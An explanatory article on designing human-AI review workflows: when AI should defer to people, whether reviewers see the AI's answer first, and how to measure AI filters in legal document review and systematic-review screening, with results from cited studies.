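The cost rule compares the AI with a person on the same case, while a fixed threshold treats people as equally reliable on every case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanomas. A fixed threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

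Learning to defer is a method that trains the model on the combined errors of the model and the person. Training counts the model's mistakes on the cases it answers and the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on. Chow's reject option is the special case in which the person is equally likely to be right on every case.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) made this practical by adding a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier. Training rewards that output on cases the person got right. The paper proves that the ideal classifier defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's own best answer.

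An organization could instead train one model to do the task and another to predict the person's errors, then compare the two. Joint training has an advantage when data are scarce, because it can fit the classifier mainly to the cases people handle less well. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70% accuracy and separate models reached 62%. With the full 50,000 images, the advantage averaged about one percentage point across experts of varying skill.

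Another test used answers drawn from real people, who were right 95.2% of the time. Joint training brought the pair to 96.3%, while separate models reached 95.1%, no better than the people alone. But the joint version passed 48% of the images to a person and the separate models only 21%, so some of the improvement may reflect more human work. A buyer should compare routing methods at the same number of human reviews.

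The main obstacle is that the method needs cases for which the organization knows both the right answer and what a person answered. A moderation log usually contains only the moderator's answer. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that training took between 700 and 179,200 labeled samples, often several thousand. If the reviewers are replaced, the system may have to be trained again. Researchers have proposed ways to train the system when human answers are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 images in their second test, so they trained a model to predict where people err and used it to fill in the other 50,000. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many decision-makers, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes.

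### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids most of that training. It turns a model's answer into a set of plausible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The software measures how strange each possible label would look for the new case, and drops the label if it would look stranger than the correct labels did in nearly all of a set of past cases. The AI decides alone when exactly one label remains.

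*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives an error guarantee whatever the distribution of the data. It also corrects the common misreading that the guaranteed error rate applies to the cases the software decides alone. With two possible labels, a set containing both is never wrong, so all the errors fall on the remaining cases. Suppose a platform sets the error rate at 5%, and the software keeps both labels for 40% of posts and one label for the other 60%. The error rate among the posts it decides alone is then 5/60, or 8.3%.

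Bary and colleagues use the same sets to choose a reviewer. If an image might show a cat or a dog, their software sends it to the person with the best record of telling cats from dogs. Reviewers can join or leave without retraining. On one dataset of 9,000 photographs, accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 92.4% for the AI alone and 98.95% for the best available person on each image, chosen in hindsight.

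The reported figure of up to 11 times less work per expert comes largely from spreading images across more people. In the most accurate version, people still labeled about 5,600 of the 9,000 images. The method needs a record for each reviewer, and with fewer than about 15 examples per label it performed worse than the best person. Unlike learning to defer, it also assumes that a reviewer is equally good at all cases with the same label.

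### Deciding what to send with the case

The threshold depends on what reviewers can see, because that affects their accuracy. Suppose that attaching the whole thread to a reported post adds 1 to the cost of review and cuts the moderator's error rate from 5% to 2%. Fewer errors save 1.50 per post, so attaching the thread is worthwhile. A reviewed post now costs 2 + 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 4 instead of 4.50, and the threshold falls from 9% to 8%. Moderators with better information should therefore see more posts.

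*Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditioned Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reviewer and the information they receive should be chosen together. Methods that learn the two choices separately can settle on the wrong pair, even with just two experts and one optional piece of information. In the paper's fact-checking test, the experts were three language models and the information was retrieved text. Without that text, each model was right about a third of the time, which is close to chance. DeBERTa rose to 43% with one passage, while Qwen3-8B gained nothing from one passage but reached 41% with five.

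When retrieval was free, choosing both together cut the average cost per case (errors plus fees) from 0.619 to 0.555. The advantage shrank as retrieval became more expensive and disappeared at the highest price tested. None of the experts was human, and a human moderator given five passages to read might skim them.

### Where thresholds fail

A confidence threshold can't catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence. In one example from Chuang and colleagues, the small model miscounted the steps in a computer-architecture problem and marked its answer as confident. They found such errors mostly in technical and highly structured subjects, and also in law, where a question's wording looks familiar but a detail changes the answer. Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade adjusts its thresholds using people's answers, but it has those answers only for cases sent to a person, so it can't learn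 about the confident errors that nobody reviewed. To find them, the organization has to send people a random sample of high-confidence cases.

Scores also become unreliable when the inputs change. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. An ambiguous post could be a joke or a threat. A novel post uses slang that wasn't in the AI's training data, and the AI may still score it highly because it has to choose among the labels it was trained on. Conformal prediction can separate the two, since an ambiguous post keeps both labels in its prediction set and a novel one can end up with none. But its guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those used for calibration, so an organization has to recheck its thresholds in live use.

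An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. If the AI gets 60 of 1,000 high-scoring posts wrong, its 6% error rate is well under the 9% limit, even if it gets a third of the 30 posts in a minority dialect wrong. Mozannar and Sontag found that routing can widen such gaps. They tested it on 24,783 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. The gap was only 3 points for the simulated reviewer, but 45 points when the two shared the work according to confidence. Learning to defer did not reduce the gap significantly. An organization therefore has to measure errors by group for the AI and reviewers combined, even when its reviewers are fair.

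Finally, a threshold sends reviewers only the cases that are hard for the AI, and people tend to do worse on those too, as in the earlier example of overlapping errors. Suppose that people get 15% of these cases wrong instead of the 5% measured on a random sample. The 10,000-case queue then costs 35,500 rather than 20,500. Sending people only the riskiest 2,000 cases would reduce the cost to 31,500, because the AI's 11% error rate on the middle group is lower than theirs. The correct threshold would be 19%, and the organization can find it only by measuring its reviewers' error rate on the cases they actually receive.

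## Deciding whether reviewers see the AI's answer first

Besides choosing what background to send with a case, an organization has to decide when, if ever, reviewers see the AI's own answer. It can:

- show the answer at once, next to the case;
- show it after the reviewer has recorded a judgment, which she may then revise;
- show it only if it differs from her judgment;
- never show it, and let a fixed rule or another person combine the two answers.

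The last option produces the parallel independent judgments described earlier. Showing the answer only on disagreement saves some reading, since a reviewer who already agrees with the AI gains little from seeing its answer.

### What an independent judgment adds

In the hypothetical queue, the AI missed 20 of the cases being sought. A reviewer judging independently would find 17 of them. If she saw the AI's all-clear first and dropped half of her suspicions as a result, she would find only 8 or 9.

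English screening centers differ in whether the second person to read a mammogram can see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two practices across 1.12 million women. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had cleared her, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Second readers therefore seem to have copied decisions to call women back but not decisions to clear them, and when both readers agree on a callback, the case usually skips arbitration. Precision was 22.1% with hidden decisions and 20.6% with visible ones, with no clear difference in cancers found. Some of this may reflect other differences between the centers, because first readers also called back fewer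 women at centers that hid their decisions, even though they had no earlier decision to influence them.

Independent review takes longer because the reviewer has to study each case in full, and she can't use anything the AI noticed that she did not. It can also produce more false flags. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues found in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018) that a blinded second reader added 82 cancers and 612 call-backs across 99,013 mammograms. Only 13% of the extra call-backs led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first reader's.

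The usefulness of independent answers also depends on the rule that combines them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected separate answers from people and GPT-5-mini to questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule would have reached about 78%. Choosing between the answers by confidence reached 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not be used to identify the questions where people would have helped.

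Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success at Google DeepMind, where an AI checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Human raters, who had not seen the AI's verdict, were right 71.3% of the time by majority vote. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

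### The MIT fact-checking experiment

Whether to show the AI's answer depends partly on which cases people receive. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, work out both choices together. The AI gives each statement a calibrated probability $x$ of being true. $V(x)$ is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see that probability. An AI deciding alone would answer "true" when $x$ is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so it would be right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. To maximize accuracy, the organization should automate the cases where

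$$V(x) < \max(x,\, 1-x)$$

A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because she could at least copy it.

The first stage of the experiment measured $V$. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw the probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer. Overall they were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The near tie concealed large differences:

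| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone, right | People who see that probability, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure. When the AI's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to copy its answer, so those are the ranges to automate.

Because $V$ is low in the middle and rises toward both ends, it also favors showing people the AI's exact probabilities over showing them an average. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.24 to half of the statements and 0.81 to the other half. People who see the exact figures get 76% right on average. If they saw only the average, 0.525, for every statement, they would get about 63% right. This assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on how the AI arrived at it.

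The second stage tested that assumption. In September 2024, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The table averages time over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the AI's view on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
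| Automate confident cases, hide the AI's view on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact view | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without help | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The predictions were off by at most 1.6 points. The largest error was for people without help, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for them.

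When people decide every case, seeing the AI's view adds about 3.5 points. Once the cases the AI is confident about are automated, it adds 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the uncertain range $V$ is nearly flat, so a reviewer gains little from learning that the AI's probability is 0.60 rather than 0.45. Hiding the AI's view also takes less human time, because the best cut-offs for that policy (0.39 and 0.68) automate slightly more cases.

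Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that the best statistical combination of the AI's probabilities and people's answers would be 75.3% accurate, barely above the best policy. But those people had already seen the AI's view, so the result doesn't show what fully independent answers could add.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to underweight the AI would have added only 0.1. Training these participants to trust the AI more would therefore have achieved little. It might help specialists, since an earlier study found that professional radiologists gave the AI too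 little weight but were not overconfident.

People also put in less effort when the AI was sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 1 than when it gave 0.5. The overall effect on the quality of people's own information was small. It was largest for statements the AI rated as probably false (below 0.25), where people's own information pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

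### The same people with a stronger AI

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of a newer AI without another experiment, by combining the measured $V$ with the new AI's probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search is right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best mix of automation and human judgment reaches 86.7% and sends 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. If people decided every statement while seeing Sol's view, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than with no human review.

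Before rounding, the best mix gains about 0.4 points, or one error prevented for every 35 reviews. At the prices used earlier (50 per error and 2 per review), the organization would spend 70 on reviews to save 50. Reviewing only the most uncertain statements might still be worthwhile.

The estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. Flaws in the reference answers also matter more at this level of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

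The participants were laypeople, and the statements were politically neutral and either true or false. Participants also learned the right answer after each statement, which moderators and radiologists seldom do. Specialists may outperform the AI over a wider range, so an organization should measure $V$ for its own reviewers. It can use existing records if reviewers saw the AI's probability and someone later established the right answer.

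### Asking the person first

Asking reviewers to record an answer before they see the AI's is meant to combine their independent judgment with the AI's information, but this works only if they are willing to revise. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording provisional answers. Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the other eleven.

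Overall accuracy was nearly the same (90% and 91%), and so was the time per image. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which they expected specialists to agree. On these, the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). The exact differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.

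In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists recorded their own estimates before seeing the AI's, but they still moved about halfway toward the AI's on average, and further under time pressure. The type of answer may partly explain the contrast with veterinary radiologists, who have to reverse a yes or a no, while pathologists can adjust a number slightly.

Doctors also revised their answers in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's response first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who answered first, scores on these decisions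 rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. The doctors were readier to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because this AI discussed the points of disagreement in writing, while the radiologists saw only a probability and a flag.

Asking reviewers for their own answer first also preserves their doubts. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice chose "I don't know" for about 35% of answers. With advice, the share was 1%, or 7% when money was at stake. If an organization passes cases to a more senior person when a reviewer is unsure, showing the AI's answer first could eliminate most of those referrals.

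### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

An organization can also show reviewers the AI's evidence but hide its conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help on the sentences where their AI was unsure. The best was a list of search results and quotations without reasoning or a verdict. With it, raters were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Without help, the figures were 71.3% and 61.5%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

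When people received the sentences the AI was unsure about, along with this evidence, and the AI decided the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided raters. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, the evidence made no detectable difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than giving them no help. The display that works best for new staff may therefore not suit them some months later.

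### Telling reviewers who made the first judgment

Reviewers who see an earlier answer may treat it differently if they know whether it came from a person or an AI. Sossavi and colleagues tested this with the four second readers who saw the first reader's marks on every mammogram. In a random half of the cases, the readers knew whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not.

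When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. This was mostly because second readers rejected more of the AI's false flags. Skepticism toward AI can't be the whole explanation, since half of the time the second readers did not know where the first reading came from. The AI's false flags may have been easier to recognize.

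The extra corrections did not make up for the AI's weaker first reads. Its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The second readers also dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all marked by the AI. They had practiced on ten cases and read a page about the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, so when they knew a read came from the AI, they also knew which mistakes to look for. The label might be less useful to reviewers without that preparation.

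### Keeping the AI blind too

An AI that sees the person's answer can copy it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Instructing the AI to work independently first is therefore not enough, and the software should withhold the person's answer until the AI has finished.

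When appraising a published study, a reviewer can fill in a checklist about its methods or reporting before seeing the AI's answers. The AI then fills in the same checklist from the study alone, without seeing the reviewer's answers. Finally, the reviewer compares the two sets of answers item by item, returns to the text wherever they differ, and records which answer stands and why.

The time this saves depends on the checklist. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* measured the accuracy of a person and an AI who worked together and deferred some items. On a checklist for how completely a study is reported, they deferred 25% to 35% of items and reached 89% to 96% accuracy, compared with 89% for one person alone. On PRECIS-2, a more complex tool, they deferred more than 70% of items and reached 80% to 86% accuracy, compared with 75% for one person. A second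 human reviewer would still have to do most of that checklist. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, so an organization using a current model should measure its own share of disagreements before deciding how many second reviewers it needs.

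## Letting AI discard documents that nobody will read

Lawyers and medical researchers both use AI as a first-pass filter on large collections of documents. Nobody reads most of the documents, unlike in designs where reviewers look at every case, whether or not they see the AI's answer first. The typical error is therefore that the AI discards a document it should have kept and nobody notices.

In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents that bear on the case, and a company may have to search a million emails, contracts and chat messages to find them. If its filter discards a damaging email, the other side may never learn that it exists. Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, screen thousands of abstracts from database searches to decide which studies to read in full. A study they drop at this stage can't affect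 the review's conclusions. A clinic that left low-risk mammograms unread would be using the same arrangement.

### How the filter works

Lawyers call the procedure technology-assisted review. It usually goes like this:

1. Lawyers read a random sample of the collection. The sample shows roughly how common relevant documents are, and the lawyers' answers later serve as a test for the AI.
2. They teach the AI what counts as relevant, either by training it on labeled examples or by describing the criteria in a prompt.
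3. The AI scores every document, which ranks the collection from most to least likely to be relevant.
4. The lawyers choose a cut-off. A lower one finds more relevant documents but also keeps more irrelevant ones.
5. People read the documents above the cut-off, or a sample of them, and stop there.
6. Someone reads a random sample of the discards to estimate how many relevant documents the filter threw away. This is the elusion test.

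Originally, lawyers trained the software once, on a fixed set of examples, before it ranked anything. In continuous active learning, reviewers train the software as they read. They mark a batch of documents, the software retrains on their answers and re-ranks the rest, and the top-ranked documents form the next batch. Relevant documents therefore come up early. When the batches contain almost none, the team stops and discards the remaining documents unread. The law firm MinterEllison's *AI and the evolution of document review and production* puts the share left unread at 20% to 40% of the collection, so people still read most of it.

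Language models let lawyers teach the software with written instructions. Law firms already write a protocol, sometimes dozens of pages long, that tells their reviewers what to look for. *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 study, tested whether GPT-4 could work from such a protocol in a live case, without labeled training documents. GPT-4 found 96% of the relevant documents, and 60% of the documents it selected were relevant. According to the manual for *aiR for Review*, a product of the software company Relativity, the product's language model judges each document separately and does not learn from earlier ones. Reviewers' mistakes therefore can't mislead the model as they can in active learning. But a badly worded prompt affects every document in the collection, so lawyers test prompts on small samples first.

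### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a filter discards 500,000 documents, and the team reads 1,500 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. Some relevant documents may still be in the pile. If a share $p$ of the discards is relevant, the chance that a random 1,500 include none is

$$(1-p)^{1500}$$

At $p$ = 0.2% this chance is about 5%. So the team can be 95% confident that no more than 0.2% of the 500,000 discards are relevant, though that could still be 1,000 documents. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the size of a sample that contains no relevant documents. If the team had sampled only 300 documents and found none relevant, the limit would be 1%, or 5,000 missed documents. If it found one relevant document among the 1,500, its best estimate would be about 330 missed documents, and the upper limit would rise to about 1,600.

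Whether 1,000 missed documents are many depends on how many the review found:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{relevant documents found} + \text{elusion} \times \text{discards}}$$

If at most 1,000 relevant documents were discarded, a review that found 19,000 has a sensitivity of at least 95%, but one that found only 1,000 may have missed half. Even a useless filter can produce low elusion. In a collection where 0.2% of documents are relevant, discarding at random would produce an elusion of 0.2%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, point out that an elusion of 3% can occur with a sensitivity of 55%, 75% or 95%.

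They recommend taking a single random sample from the whole collection, including the documents the review kept. Senior lawyers who took no part in the review judge the sample without knowing how the review classified each document. In their example, a sample of 1,600 from a collection of a million documents contains 400 relevant ones. The review had found 350 of those, so its sensitivity is 87.5%, give or take 3.3 points. The sample must be larger when relevant documents are rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, it would need about 40,000 documents to contain 400 relevant ones.

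Sampling from the whole queue also covers the documents that people read and wrongly rejected. In the invented queue, the reviewer had dismissed 27 of the 47 cases that the filter arrangement missed, so a test of the AI's discards could have found at most the other 20.

### Evidence from document review

Courts accepted technology-assisted review partly because of research comparing it with human review. In the best-known early study, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (2011), Grossman and Cormack argued that the method can produce better results with less work than having people read everything. A federal judge cited several such studies when approving the method the following year in *Da Silva Moore*. That evidence concerned software trained on labeled examples, so we can infer little from it about the accuracy of a prompted language model.

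Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested aiR for Review on 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments, that a company had collected in response to a regulator's subpoena. The software ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The researchers adapted the prompt from the original reviewers' instructions and tried it on batches of 50 documents. The AI relied too heavily on certain industry terms as signs of relevance, so they reworded the prompt twice. Two lawyers who had led the original review then judged all 1,600 documents afresh, and the AI's results were compared with their judgments.

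| AI's rating | Documents | Relevant, according to the two lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Processing error | 16 | 9 |

If the lawyers keep only the documents rated relevant, sensitivity is 83.9% (469 of 559) and precision is 84.7%. This sensitivity figure replaces the 89% given in a pre-publication version of the article. Keeping the borderline documents as well raises sensitivity to 96.2% and lowers precision to 58.4%. With so few rating levels, a designer can't set a cut-off between these two options.

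However, people could read the borderline documents and the ones the software failed to process, a total of 384 documents, or 24% of the sample. If the readers made no mistakes, the process would miss only 12 of the 559 relevant documents, for a sensitivity of 97.9%. Most of the AI's misses were in groups it had already marked as doubtful, so they don't have to go unnoticed.

The remaining weaknesses came largely from information the software lacked. It read only extracted text, and the researchers had to exclude about 6% of the documents beforehand because they had too little text, too much or none. It also had no access to dates stored outside the text. When the researchers asked it to find documents on an issue limited to 2023, it tagged 93, and only 17 were right. They gave up on tagging a set of industry workpapers by issue, partly because the extracted text did not show which checklist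 boxes were ticked. A more capable model would still need the missing information, so a filter should pass such documents to people.

### One lawyer with a prompt, or 24 people

The same lead author then ran a larger comparison, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review* (2026), at the law firm Redgrave. It used about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, a violation of them, or reckless disregard for them, so merely mentioning opioid sales was not enough. One workflow used aiR for Review. In the other, a team of 24 people worked with continuous active learning. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers and marked 73 as relevant. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, gives these results:

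| | Prompted language model | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The two elusion rates correspond to roughly 400 and 1,200 missed documents in the full collection, even though the rates look similar. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so each sensitivity figure could be off by around ten points, but the gap between them is too wide to be due to chance.

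The time saved is less certain. At 29% precision, the AI would have flagged about 10,000 of the 45,000 documents. If lawyers want to read those before handing them over, 18 hours would allow six or seven seconds for each. Reading them at a minute each would add about 165 hours, which is still far less than the team needed.

Precision is low partly because only 7% of the documents here were relevant, compared with 35% in the test on 1,600 documents. If the AI had the same sensitivity and specificity as in that test, its precision at 7% prevalence would be about 45%. The rest of the drop may come from the harder legal standard.

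The team's own quality check had reported that the team found 100% of the relevant documents. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* how a standard check could be so wrong. When a reviewer marks a relevant document as irrelevant, the team drops it from the set it will hand over, and the software trains on the mistake. The check samples what the team has set aside and can't detect that kind of error. If the people doing the check share the reviewers' misunderstanding of the legal standard, they will repeat the error. Cameron notes that the study's 64% applies to this team and setup, and that another team using active learning might do much better.

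These results come from people with a stake in the technology. Redgrave specializes in document discovery and uses such tools for its clients. Keeling's summary appeared on the blog of Relativity, which sells both of the tools compared. Cimplifi, which provides document-review services, describes itself in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) as a neutral participant that helped establish the baseline. These interests don't make the counts wrong, and Keeling openly reports the AI's poor precision, but a buyer should repeat the test on its own documents.

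### Screening abstracts for systematic reviews

Two studies presented at a conference in November 2026 show how much results can vary when AI screens abstracts. Younan, Gao and colleagues, in *Human, AI, or Both?*, compared three workflows on 4,252 records, with a person adjudicating the results of each:

| Workflow | Sensitivity | Specificity | Time per abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 64.8% | 99.8% | about 1 minute |
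| Person and AI | 14.3% | 99.7% | 9 to 15 seconds |
| AI only | 39.4% | 99.9% | under 1 second |

Two people needed about 71 hours to screen the whole set, and the AI needed less than one. But the AI alone missed three in five relevant studies, and the person and AI together missed six in seven. Specificity above 99% doesn't reflect these misses, because any workflow that discards nearly everything will have high specificity.

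Oddly, adding a person made the AI's result worse. One possible reason is that an abstract was kept only if both chose to keep it, which would lose any study that either one missed. Another is that 9 to 15 seconds leave little time to disagree with the AI. Younan and colleagues don't say how the two decisions were combined, which AI was used or how many studies were relevant, so their figures are a reason for caution about this setup but don't show what AI screening can do in general. They work for Evimed, a consultancy, and conclude that people need to rescreen the excluded studies, which would use up much of the time saved.

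A cheaper option is to have a second AI check the first one's discards. In *Multi-AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews Concentrates Human Review*, Witkowski, Martin and colleagues tested this on 26,778 records from five reviews. The main model was GPT-5 nano, the smallest in its family, and a still smaller model re-screened its exclusions. In reviews where the two models made different mistakes, the second recovered 60% to 75% of the relevant studies the first had discarded. This raised sensitivity from 96.3% to 98.9% in a review on chronic liver disease. In other reviews, the second model recovered only 5% to 26% because it mostly repeated the first one's mistakes.

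The difference arises because the two models make some of the same errors, just as an AI second reader can miss the same cancers as a radiologist. Researchers also need to know the number of false alarms as well as the recovery rate, since a second model that rejected every exclusion would recover 100% of the misses but save no work. Before relying on a second model, they should test it on the relevant studies that the first model is known to have missed and on a sample of correct exclusions.

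Witkowski and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Crystallise, also tested a workflow in which three models voted. The software discarded a record if all three rejected it and kept it if all three accepted it, and people judged the rest. In the two reviews with the most precise criteria, this settled 57% to 62% of records automatically, with a sensitivity of at least 99%. In a cancer review with broader criteria, human screeners judged 38% of the unanimously rejected records to be relevant, though there were relatively few such records. Agreement among models is not enough to justify discarding a record unread.

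### When the human answers are wrong

Each of these measurements relies on somebody's judgment being correct. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, acknowledges that people assume human screeners are 100% accurate when they rarely are. Two people working together found only 64.8% of the relevant studies in the comparison by Younan and colleagues. When Keeling and colleagues tested their prompt on a first batch of 50 documents, the AI and the original reviewers disagreed about six. The lawyers who settled the disagreements sided with the AI on five.

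If human answers are this unreliable, a low score may reflect errors in the reference more than errors by the AI. The Redgrave comparison included a partial test of this. After the blind review, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had flagged, now with the AI's reasons and citations. He changed ten to relevant and, according to Cameron, moved six more to borderline. If all ten changes were right, he had originally found 73 of 83 relevant documents, or 88%, the same share that the AI found when scored against his original answers.

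Keeling presents the changes as evidence that the AI helps experts notice what they missed. Cameron objects that the AI may have persuaded the expert rather than corrected him, since no second expert judged the changed answers. The test also ran in only one direction. Nobody gave the expert reasons to doubt the 73 documents he had marked as relevant, and nobody re-examined the documents that he and the AI had both rejected. Cameron proposes repeating the experiment in both directions, with an independent expert to decide whether each change was correct.

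As in the invented queue, documents wrongly marked as relevant make the AI look worse than it is. When the expert and the AI both overlook a relevant document, it counts as a correct discard, which makes the AI look better than it is.

Human errors affect the elusion test too. Suppose the person who reads the 1,500 discards recognizes only 64% of relevant documents, the share that Redgrave's team found. Finding no relevant documents in the sample then limits the true elusion to about 0.31% instead of 0.2%, so the pile of 500,000 could contain nearly 1,600 relevant documents instead of 1,000. It makes sense to give this job to the most careful reader available, since 1,500 documents are few compared with the collection.

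### How much proof others can demand

Cochrane lets authors use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the quality of the review. In March 2026 a group of organizations that includes Cochrane published new guidance under the name RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). As Cochrane explains, the guidance sorts uses of AI into five categories:

- acceptable for use;
- human verification required, which usually means that a person reads the entire output;
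- requires validation within the review;
- exploratory and supplementary use;
- not acceptable for use.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* places any use of AI for screening in the category that requires validation within the review. Review authors must test the AI on their own review and show that it performs adequately, for example about as well as a person. They must also disclose how they tested it and justify its use. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, from the vendor Nested Knowledge, adds that review authors may then use the AI's decisions without checking each one.

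The guidance doesn't set a pass mark, because researchers have not agreed on one. Flemyng, who heads editorial policy at Cochrane, and Lenkewitz list reasons to consider not using a tool, such as that the only evidence for its accuracy comes from its developer, or that nobody can audit its output. The people behind RAISE have interests of their own. One of its leaders designed EPPI-Reviewer, a program for managing systematic reviews, according to a biography published by the National Academies.

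To get independent evidence, Cochrane is comparing AI tools with its usual methods in about 15 review updates. It chose the first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and planned to have results in late 2026.

Companies in American lawsuits can disclose less about how they review documents. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accuse the company of overcharging them through monopoly practices. LinkedIn told them in May 2026 that it would run 25 keyword searches on its employees' files and pass the results to an AI tool, aiR for Review, which would make the final decision on each document. People would check only samples from each category. The subscribers asked the court to order LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the AI.

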